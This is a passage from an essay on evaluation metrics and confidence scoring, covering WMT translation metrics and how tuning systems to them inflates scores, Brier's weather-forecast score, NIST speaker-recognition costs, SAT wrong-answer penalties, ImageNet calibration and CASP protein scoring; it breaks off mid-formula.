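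By 2022 the WMT organisers considered the evidence strong enough to advise directly against using BLEU. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", compared metrics with expert ratings of news, social media, e-commerce and chat translations. It appeared 16 years after the critique by Callison-Burch and colleagues.

BLEU has since lost its official role at WMT. The automatic ranking for 2025 combined three learned metrics with ratings from two large language models, and did not use BLEU (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). For Bhojpuri and Maasai, however, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts matching characters and words, because nobody had established whether the learned metrics were reliable in those languages. Simple matching scores are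 still useful where there are too few human ratings to train or check a learned metric.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of papers for 2025 or 2026, so the share that still rely on BLEU is unknown. Researchers still calculate it, often alongside other metrics. The change at WMT is easier to date because a small group of organisers could decide on it.

### Gains that human judges did not confirm

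The learned metrics soon became targets too. A developer can generate many candidate translations of a sentence and use COMET to choose one. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a program scores each candidate using the other candidates as references and keeps the one with the highest average score.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025), Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues measured the effect on English-to-Chinese translation. They had a language model produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence, used different metrics to choose between them, and compared the chosen translations with the model's ordinary output. BLEURT is another learned metric.

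| Candidates chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Each learned metric gave higher scores to translations it had been used in choosing. By an earlier rule of thumb, the gain of 1.2 COMET points would mean people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. The fall in BLEU does not refute this, since a better translation can match the reference less closely. Human ratings from WMT's 2024 evaluation are more informative. Pombal and colleagues found that COMET scores were also too high relative to those ratings when COMET had been used in selecting the translations.

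Evaluating with a different learned metric only partly solves the problem, because these metrics learn from similar data and share some biases. In the other three translation directions that the researchers studied, translations chosen with COMET scored well on BLEURT, and vice versa. Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen in this way, so some of the improvement is real, but the metric exaggerates its size. Using a metric to select training data caused milder distortion, and the resulting systems also improved on most of the other metrics.

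The same problem appeared in open competition at WMT. In 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B ranked first in the automatic evaluation of all 11 language pairs, but human judges placed it in the top group for only eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, reached the top group in nine. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) gives as the likely cause that COMET was used both to select Tower's translations and to help rank the systems.

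The gap between automatic and human rankings was larger in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one of the automatic rankings, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall and was best in 14 language pairs. For translation into Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking had put Gemini eighth. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while GPT-4.1, one of the two language models acting as judges, gave it 75.0 and Gemini 84.5. Using language models as judges is not a safe alternative either, because some participants had already used the organisers' judging method as a reward in training.

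These errors could affect which systems people evaluated. In 2025 there were 36 teams, but the budget typically covered human evaluation of only 18 systems per language pair. The organisers used the automatic ranking to choose those systems, and the rest kept their automatic rank as their final one. A team that had tuned its system to the metrics could therefore take the place of one whose translations people would have preferred.

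For 2026 the organisers removed the automatic ranking from this process. In WMT (2026), they promised human evaluation of every main entry except obviously broken ones and, if too many groups enter, possibly the weakest unrestricted systems. They planned to use a sampling method to allocate the judges' time and to release no preliminary automatic results. They seem to have carried out the plan, since *Hy-MT3* (2026), a translation paper from November, cites their report under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". Developers can still tune their systems to COMET, but this now helps their WMT ranking only if people also prefer the translations.

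## Scoring confidence in weather forecasts, speaker recognition and school exams

BLEU gave translation systems no credit for marking a phrase as doubtful. In three other communities, confidence or declining to answer affected scores for decades. American weather forecasters publish the chance of rain as a percentage, and meteorologists check those percentages against the weather. Developers of speaker recognition systems score worse in NIST's evaluations if they set their decision thresholds badly. Students who took the SAT, an American college admission test, used to lose a quarter of a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a blank. Meteorologists and speaker recognition researchers have kept their scores, with adjustments, while the SAT dropped its penalty in 2016.

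### Brier's score for the chance of rain

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that verification scores tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather, so a forecaster may end up "playing the system". He thought a score could avoid this if forecasters stated probabilities.

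In Brier's original version of the score, the forecaster gives a probability for every possible outcome, and the scorer adds up the squared errors for each forecast and averages the totals. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and it rains, the total is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it stays dry, the total is 1.28. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are certain and always wrong score 2. The version in common use today counts only the probability of rain, which halves every figure.

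Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts. It rained on three of the ten. The table compares the forecaster's score with the scores for giving the same forecast every time. Brier gives the first three figures, and the last follows from his formula.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's own probabilities | 0.19 |
| 30% chance of rain every time | 0.42 |
| 20% chance of rain every time | 0.44 |
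| Certainly no rain, every time | 0.60 |

Forecasting "certainly no rain" every time would be 70% accurate, which is respectable for a forecast that requires no skill, but it comes last under Brier's score. A forecaster with no skill does best under that score by stating the long-run frequency of rain, and a skilled one can do much better. Saying 30% every time is perfectly calibrated over these ten occasions, but it doesn't distinguish wet occasions from dry ones, so it scores more than twice as badly as the real forecaster.

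The squaring is essential. If the scorer cubed the size of each difference instead, large errors would weigh so heavily that a forecaster who believed rain was 90% likely would do best to say 75%. Scored on the probability of rain alone, that forecast would have an expected score of 0.056, against 0.074 for saying 90%. (The best odds to state would be the square root of the odds the forecaster believed, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.) A forecaster who believed rain was 10% likely would say 25%. Forecasts would bunch towards the middle, and the public would have trouble telling a near-certainty from a fair chance. Scoring the plain difference, as in the earlier rain example, pushes forecasters towards certainty instead.

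Brier grouped 85 early forecasts by the stated chance of rain. It rained only half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more, and 40% of the time when the forecaster had said 60–79%. Forecasts below 20% were about right, with rain 7% of the time. Some colleagues at the Weather Bureau criticised the new score. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

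### Nationwide rain probabilities from 1965

According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), meteorologists had been trying to quantify the uncertainty of their forecasts for more than half a century when the Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. After experimenting for several years, the Bureau, which became the National Weather Service in 1970, added lines such as "the probability of precipitation today is 30%" to its public forecasts. Some forecasters and some of the public resisted at first, but by the early 1970s the percentages seemed to be an accepted part of the forecast.

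The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler spent years studying how well forecasters did this. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments they ran in four forecast offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on results from the national programme as well as from experiments, and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. "Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated. In Brier's 85 forecasts, by contrast, rain was much rarer than the high percentages implied.

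It is hard to say how much the score contributed to this, because forecasters also made such forecasts all year round and found out within a day or so whether it had rained. No comparable group issued rain probabilities under a bad score. A proper scoring rule at least gave forecasters no reason to abandon calibration once they had learned it.

*The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* points out that years after the Weather Service began giving percentages for rain, it still predicted maximum and minimum temperatures as a single figure or a range, with no probability attached. Murphy and Winkler tested an alternative, in which the forecaster gives a range and the probability that the temperature will fall inside it. Apparently, forecasters could express their doubts about temperature, but nobody had decided to ask for them.

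Murphy came to see leaving out uncertainty as a kind of dishonesty. In a 1993 passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, he called it "an extreme form of inconsistency". By inconsistency he meant a mismatch between what forecasters believe and what they tell the public.

Brier's score is now standard teaching. Wilson's Environment Canada training slides, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, present it as the measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, alongside a *skill score* that compares a forecaster with a simple reference such as the long-run frequency of rain. For Brier's ten forecasts, the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 55%. The comparison is useful because a desert forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by giving a 1% chance of rain every day, but the skill score would show no improvement over the reference.

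### Detection costs in speaker recognition

NIST has evaluated speaker recognition systems since 1996. In each trial, a system receives a recording of a known person and a second recording, and must decide whether that person is speaking in the second one. It can miss a true match or raise a false alarm by accepting a different speaker. The system also submits a score for each trial, which is higher the more likely a match seems. Before seeing the answers, its developers must choose the threshold above which a trial counts as a match.

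NIST could have scored only how well the numbers separate matches from non-matches. It asked for decisions too because, in the words of NIST (2010), choosing the threshold is "a challenging research problem in and of itself". The headline metric was a *detection cost*:

cost = C(miss) × P(miss) × P(target) + C(fa) × P(fa) × (1 − P(target)).

Here P(miss) is the share of true matches that the system misses, and P(fa) is the share of non-matches that it accepts. To represent an imagined application, the organisers choose the penalty for a miss, the penalty for a false alarm, and the assumed share of trials that are true matches. This assumed share can differ from the share in the test data.

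Until 2008, a miss cost 10, a false alarm cost 1, and the assumed share of matches was 1%. NIST divided the result by the cost of the best strategy that ignores the recordings, which under these values is to reject everything. The normalised cost is then

P(miss) + 9.9 × P(fa).

A system that rejects every trial scores 1, so developers could see at once whether theirs was worth using. In 2010, NIST made both errors cost 1 and lowered the assumed share of matches to 0.1%, and the normalised cost in the core test became

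P(miss) + 999 × P(fa).

The table shows both costs for one imagined system at three thresholds, and for a system that rejects everything.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost before 2010 | Cost in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 4% | 0.45 | 40.0 |
| Moderate | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 10.1 |
| Strict | 40% | 0.02% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the moderate threshold is the best one under the old weights, but the developers chose the lenient one. Their *actual cost* is 0.45, and their *minimum cost*, which NIST can calculate using the correct answers, is 0.20. The badly set threshold accounts for the whole gap of 0.25. NIST reported both figures, so a group could see whether it needed a better way to compare voices or only a better cut-off. In the TREC filtering track, by comparison, a poor utility score could result from either problem.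 Gonzalez-Rodriguez, in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, a history of these tests up to 2014, considers the threshold perhaps the most critical part of an entry, because a system that separates speakers very well can still do very badly with the wrong threshold.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The detection cost tests a threshold for one application. A bank that lets customers in by voice and an agency searching intercepted calls need different thresholds, and a system tuned for one may be badly wrong for the other. To address this, Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed a cost in 2006 that scores *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. Users can combine it with their own costs and estimate of how common matches are.

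For a same-speaker trial with likelihood ratio s, the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/s). For a different-speaker trial, it is log₂(1 + s). The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) averages the mean penalties for the two kinds of trial. Cllr is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, which, like Brier's, is proper.

| Likelihood ratio | Cost if same speaker | Cost if different speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
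| 100 | 0.014 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 13.3 |

A ratio of 1 means that the system found no evidence either way in the recordings, and a system that always returns 1 has a Cllr of 1. Exaggerating a ratio of 100 to 10,000 barely improves the score on a true match, but it doubles an already high penalty on a false match. A few very confident errors can therefore push a good system's Cllr above 1, meaning that a user would have been better off without it.

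NIST offered Cllr as an optional measure from 2006. According to Gonzalez-Rodriguez, it soon became widely used, and groups that merged several systems into one entry usually chose the combination that minimised Cllr.

### What changed in 2010

The 2010 change of weights made a false alarm count about a hundred times more relative to a miss. The likelihood ratio above which a system should accept a match rose from 9.9 to 999. The new weights suited searches through large collections of calls in which the wanted speaker seldom appears. Doddington (2012) notes in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* that very low false alarm rates are what matter in intelligence work.

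"Initially, participants were at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems," recall Brümmer and de Villiers (2013) in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, and NIST underestimated how many trials it needed. Speaker recognition researchers follow a rule of thumb that an error rate is trustworthy only if it comes from at least 30 errors. Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*, expected the best thresholds under the new weights to produce false alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Getting 30 false alarms takes 30,000 different-speaker trials at a rate of 0.1% and 300,000 at 0.01%. One of the main telephone conditions had 29,665 such trials, enough for about three false alarms at 0.01%.

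At participants' request, NIST added an extended test of about 6.5 million trials, which paired up all the available speakers. Developers had the same problem with their own practice data. *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*, by a team from the company Agnitio, Brno University of Technology and the Canadian institute CRIM, reports that calibration generally broke down at thresholds where the practice data contained fewer than 30 false alarms. The team therefore created many more different-speaker trials, which is easy because any two people's recordings make one, though few other fields can get extra test items so easily.

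Many systems had lower false alarm rates that year. The organisers thought their new measure "may have helped to focus research" on that region (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011, *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*). Their caution is sensible, because developers can reduce false alarms just by raising the threshold, which also increases misses, and because better methods arrived at the same time. Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020) recall in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*, a history of the Brno group, that their main effort in 2010 went into *i-vectors*, a compact way of representing a voice that soon dominated the field. Their only comment on the new weights is that they had to enlarge their practice data.

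The effect on tools is easier to trace. A five-week workshop in Brno that summer produced the BOSARIS toolkit, free software that calibrates scores and plots the results over a wide range of thresholds. The toolkit also marks where there are too few errors to trust the curve. Matějka and colleagues wrote almost a decade later that researchers still used it widely.

In 2012 NIST adjusted the rule again, averaging the cost at the 2010 weights with the cost at a second, more lenient setting. This made the rule harder to game. Brümmer and de Villiers explain that when there is only one known setting, a developer can get the threshold right by shifting all the scores by a constant. Using several settings means the scale of the scores has to be right as well.

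### Calibration as routine, and in court

Calibration then became an ordinary step in building a system. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) calls logistic regression the standard recipe. It fits a straight line from the raw score to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, much as Microsoft's filtering system at TREC had converted match scores to probabilities. Even models that should in theory produce good likelihood ratios typically don't in practice, according to *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers*, so developers still correct their output.

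Forensic scientists had a separate reason to want calibrated likelihood ratios. An expert who compares a threatening phone call with a suspect's voice doesn't know how likely it was, before anyone analysed the recording, that the suspect made the call, and it isn't the expert's job to decide. *From understanding to justifying* describes the likelihood-ratio framework, in which the expert states only how much more likely the speech features are if the suspect is the speaker than if someone else from the relevant population is. The court weighs that alongside the other evidence. An overstated ratio could contribute to a wrongful conviction, so the size of the ratio matters as well as which explanation it supports.

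Cllr has also spread to research without an automatic recogniser. *On the speaker discriminatory power asymmetry regarding acoustic-phonetic parameters* uses it to judge which measurable features of a voice help tell people apart, and treats values around or above 1 as a sign that a feature helps little. Everyday forensic practice has changed less, and in most cases linguists still listen to the recordings and measure them by hand.

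Scoring confidence did not protect the field from the drawbacks of shared evaluation. Gonzalez-Rodriguez describes entries that differed only in small details, consortia that merged dozens of systems nobody would run in practice, and little reward for risky new ideas. Critics made much the same complaints about the speech evaluations. But participation remained strong. In 2010, 58 sites took part, a record at the time, even though the scoring rule had just become much stricter. For a related challenge in 2019, NIST received 1,347 submissions from 67 organisations.

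### The quarter-point penalty on the SAT

The SAT's penalty for wrong answers is a familiar precedent for those who compare language models with exam-takers. On multiple-choice questions with five options, a correct answer earned 1 point, a blank earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. The penalty was meant to make blind guessing no better on average than leaving a blank. A student who picks at random is right one time in five, so the expected gain is 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

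In the terms of the first section, the error penalty L was 0.25 and the threshold t was 0.2. A student who could rule out even one option had at least a one in four chance of guessing correctly from the rest, and should have answered. Leaving a question blank never gave a higher expected score than guessing. The penalty was therefore much too weak to reward students for admitting doubt, though many probably read it as a warning against guessing.

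It also had less effect on luck than one might expect. If a student answers all N questions and gets C right, the score is

C − (N − C)/4 = 1.25 × C − 0.25 × N.

If every student answers every question, the penalty for wrong answers leaves them in the same order as a simple count of correct answers, so it can change the ranking only when some students leave blanks. Two students might each know the answers to 40 of 60 questions and be able to narrow the other 20 down to three options. One guesses on those 20 and gains an average of a sixth of a point on each, for an expected score of 43.3. The other leaves them blank and scores 40, although the two differ only in their willingness to take a risk.

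The College Board, which owns the SAT, dropped the deduction for wrong answers when it redesigned the test in March 2016, and reduced the number of options from five to four. Since then a blank has earned the same as a wrong answer, so students have no scoring reason to leave a question blank.

### Who leaves questions blank

Researchers have mostly studied this problem by comparing men and women. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports a laboratory experiment with practice questions from the SAT II history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly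 lower.

Chile's national university admission exam, the PSU, had the same quarter-point penalty on questions with five options. According to the Council of Rectors' *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, a notice that came with practice tests, only correct answers would count from the December 2014 exams. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) compared men's and women's results before and after the change.

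Women had skipped considerably more questions than men under the penalty, and removing it shrank that difference. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. For high-performing students, a few points can decide a place at a selective university.

The reform applied to everyone at once, so Coffman and Klinowski had no group of students who continued under the old rule. But they compared men and women within each year, and a harder or easier exam would have affected both. Any other explanation would need something else that changed at the same time for women but not for men, and most strongly among the best students. The exam also had real stakes, which most laboratory experiments on guessing lack.

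Giving partial credit for a blank or an "I don't know" presents test-takers with the same kind of choice as penalising errors, and can sort them by temperament in much the same way. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests. On half of the questions, a blank and a wrong answer both scored 0, and on the other half a blank earned 1 point. Girls left more blanks than boys even when a blank earned nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the reward widened the difference by another 0.14. The reward also moved girls about ten places further down the ranking.

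The pattern varies by exam track and subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* finds that, on the Turkish college admission test, women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track but not significantly more in the others. Within the quantitative track, the difference was larger in mathematics and on hard questions, and it reversed in literature. This suggests that skipping depends on people's confidence in the subject as well as on any general dislike of risk.

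One experiment found the opposite effect on marks. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, gave more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university a final exam in which only some questions carried a penalty, and assigned the versions at random. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Attitudes to risk affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores. Strong students coped better with the penalty, and more of the strong students were women. Random assignment makes this good evidence for that course, but one class is a narrower sample than a whole country's school-leavers, and the women in this one were unusually strong students.

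Together, the studies show that a penalty makes an exam measure willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Which group this disadvantages depends on the subject and who is taking the exam.

An exam can also let students express partial knowledge. In *elimination testing*, students cross out the options they know to be wrong and earn credit for each, so someone who has narrowed a question to two options doesn't have to guess or leave it blank. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this with ordinary penalties for wrong answers. The share of students who left at least one question blank fell by 28.3% on average, while average grades did not rise. The method is closer to a weather forecast than to the SAT, because the answer shows how unsure the student is.

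### Why the exam penalty went and the other scores stayed

All three communities could check the answers. Forecasters can see whether it rained, NIST knows who is speaking on its recordings, and exams have answer keys. So having correct answers can't explain why the SAT and Chile dropped a rule of this kind while forecasters and speaker recognition researchers kept theirs.

How people used the output explains more. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay acts on a single forecast, and a 30% chance of rain calls for a different decision than an 80% chance. An analyst or a court acts on a single comparison of voices. Because their needs differ, they want to know how strong the evidence is, and a score that rewards accurate confidence improves the output they use. Nobody acts on a student's answer to an exam question, because the examiner already knows the answer. Universities use only the total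 mark, to rank applicants. A blank can only help them judge the student, and it does that poorly if cautious and ignorant students both leave blanks.

Repeated practice matters too. Forecasters issue probabilities every day and soon learn whether they have been overconfident. A speaker recognition group can run its system on thousands of old trials and adjust the threshold. If NIST's rule penalises an overcautious system, its developers can correct it in an afternoon, without having treated anyone unfairly. A student sits an admission exam once or a few times, usually without finding out which guesses would have gained marks. It is also unclear that students should have to learn when to guess, since a university isn't trying to select people for their skill at setting thresholds.

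The organisations that set the rules also differed in how freely they could impose them. The Weather Bureau employed the forecasters and published the forecasts, so it could adopt a score and wait for people to get used to it. NIST worked for sponsors who needed few false alarms, and when it changed the weights, the participants had to adapt. Exam authorities have to defend their rules to students, parents and universities, who can object that a penalty for wrong answers is unfair. In the United States, students could also choose the ACT, a rival test without a penalty. That may have made the SAT's penalty harder to keep, though I know of no evidence that it was the deciding factor.

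## Image recognition and protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2022

Deep neural networks transformed both image recognition and protein structure prediction, and a shared evaluation in each field showed how well they worked. The organisers of the main image test ranked systems by accuracy alone. The organisers of the protein test also scored predictors' estimates of their own errors, and biologists now use such estimates to decide which parts of a predicted structure to trust.

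### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly challenge on part of it. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories, then used them to label new photos whose official labels the organisers withheld. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that labelling every object in every photo would have cost too much, so each photo had one official label. A photo labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, with no indication of which to name. The organisers therefore let systems give up to five labels per photo. The headline metric, *top-5 error*, was the share of photos for which none of these labels matched the official one.

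The scoring did not penalise wrong labels among the five, so a system did best to give all five, however doubtful. Five random labels would include the right one for one photo in 200, while a blank answer never would. The organisers also tried a measure that treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it in 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measure. In a separate task from 2013, systems marked the position of each object and attached a confidence score. The organisers used those scores only to rank the detections, much as TREC had ranked answers in 2002, so systems gained nothing from calibration there either.

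The table gives the top-5 errors of the best two teams each year, counting only entries trained on the data provided.

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | deep network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | deep networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | deep network |

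Before 2012, the leading teams chose by hand which features of an image their programs measured, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those measurements. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a deep network that learned its own features. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of the same kind, and almost all did in 2014.

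This change was much faster than any in the speech evaluations, and it fits Church and Liberman's view that benchmarks helped deep networks become accepted. It is also the convergence that Koch and Peterson call a monoculture. But the ranking was only part of the cause, because the challenge also supplied far more training data than earlier image tests, and graphics processors made it practical to train large networks. Results on the detection task give a rough idea of how much improved methods contributed. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6%, or 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 dataset. The team's improved system reached 32.0% on the same dataset.

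### Accurate but overconfident networks

An image network gives each label a probability, and the highest one serves as its confidence in its answer. The ImageNet ranking did not score these probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues checked them in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found that newer networks were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated.

Their main measure was the *expected calibration error*. A program sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 45% of them right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%.

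The table gives some of their results. LeNet-5 is a small network designed in the 1990s, and the ResNets are much deeper networks from the mid-2010s. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are tests of sorting small photos into 10 and 100 categories. The last column shows the calibration error after a simple correction.

| Test | Network | Wrong answers | Calibration error | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
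| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

The overconfidence is surprising because developers train these networks with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. In theory, a network that minimised it on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. But training data are limited, and once a network labels nearly all of its training photos correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the logarithmic score on test photos got worse late in training while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, rather than when the logarithmic score was best, would therefore leave a developer with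 a more overconfident network.

Ranking networks by accuracy could make their calibration worse, even though nobody wants overconfident networks. Guo and his co-authors did not show that the ImageNet ranking had this effect, because they studied network design rather than competitions. They say they cannot claim causality even for the design features they examined, such as greater depth.

The correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for three labels are 4, 2 and 1. Each label's probability is proportional to eᶻ, where z is its score, so the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on photos set aside for the purpose. Finding it takes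 a fraction of a second. Speaker recognition developers correct their scores in a similar way.

Temperature scaling does not change the order in which a model ranks the labels, so it changes neither accuracy nor top-5 error. Applying it to an ImageNet entry would not have affected the entry's rank, so teams had no competitive reason to use it.

### Better calibration without a reward

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Several recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated without any correction. They included the Vision Transformer, which adapts a network design from language processing, and BiT, which is based on the ResNet design that Guo and colleagues had studied.

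Some of the earlier pattern remained. Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, and so were BiT models that trained for longer. But larger models were better calibrated on photos that had been deliberately blurred or otherwise corrupted. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. One BiT model had a calibration error of about 1.8% after temperature scaling, whether it had first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture matters most, though they did not isolate which part of it.

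Ranking by accuracy therefore doesn't have to produce overconfident systems. But the ranking did not reward calibration, so the improvement looks like a side effect of designs that researchers adopted for other reasons, and a later design could reverse it.

### A second ImageNet test set

By the late 2010s, researchers had tested their models on the same public ImageNet photos for years, and might have tuned them to those photos. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting 10,000 new photos from the same website and a similar period. They hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

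Every model did worse. Accuracy, now counting only a model's top label, fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner's design, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old photos was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been tuning their models to the old photos, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than the early ones.

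Recht and his co-authors think the new photos were a little harder. When they chose only the easiest of their candidate photos, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. The gains in accuracy were therefore real, at least for photos of this kind. With the learned translation metrics, by contrast, human judges confirmed only part of the improvement. ImageNet's score compared each answer with a label that people had checked, so developers had no flawed automatic metric to exploit.

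### CASP's blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. In the early 1990s several groups reported success in predicting shapes from sequences. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that some of these groups may have "predicted" shapes they already knew.

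John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, experimental laboratories provide sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Groups submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which group made which prediction. In 2006, automated servers had 48 hours for each protein and human experts about three weeks. The organisers cancelled four proteins that year because their structures had come out early (Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues, 2007, *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*).

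CASP's main score since 1998 has been GDT_TS, the global distance test. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages and does not depend on how confident the predictor was. If 30% of residues are within 1 ångström, 55% within 2, 75% within 4 and 90% within 8, GDT_TS is 62.5. A score around 20 means a largely random structure, and one around 50 means roughly the right overall fold. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure from an experiment.

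Progress on this score largely stopped after 2002 and resumed only around 2016, although the test and the score stayed the same. By then, researchers had found better ways to use mutations that tend to occur together to infer which residues touch, and deep networks later made much better use of this information. AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, ranked first in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best group was below 60.

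### Scoring predictors' error estimates

CASP's organisers let predictors estimate their own errors long before those estimates affected the template-based ranking described below. Starting with the second round, in 1996, predictors could attach a reliability estimate to each residue, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. In 2006 the organisers added a category in which groups judged the accuracy of other groups' models.

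*Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) give the formulas that assessors used in later rounds. Until 2020 the formulas were for proteins with a known relative whose structure could serve as a template. In 2022 the assessors ranked all single-chain proteins together.

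| Round | Share of the ranking score for error estimates |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2018 | one third |
| 2020 | one quarter |
| 2022 | one fifth |

These are large shares, but not every CASP ranking included error estimates. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* covers a task in which groups improved an existing model, and its ranking formula has no term for error estimates.

The 2016 measure, called the accuracy self-estimate, compares the estimated error e of each residue with its actual distance d from the right position, both in ångströms:

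self-estimate = 100 × (1 − average of |S(e) − S(d)|), where S(x) = 1/(1 + (x/5)²).

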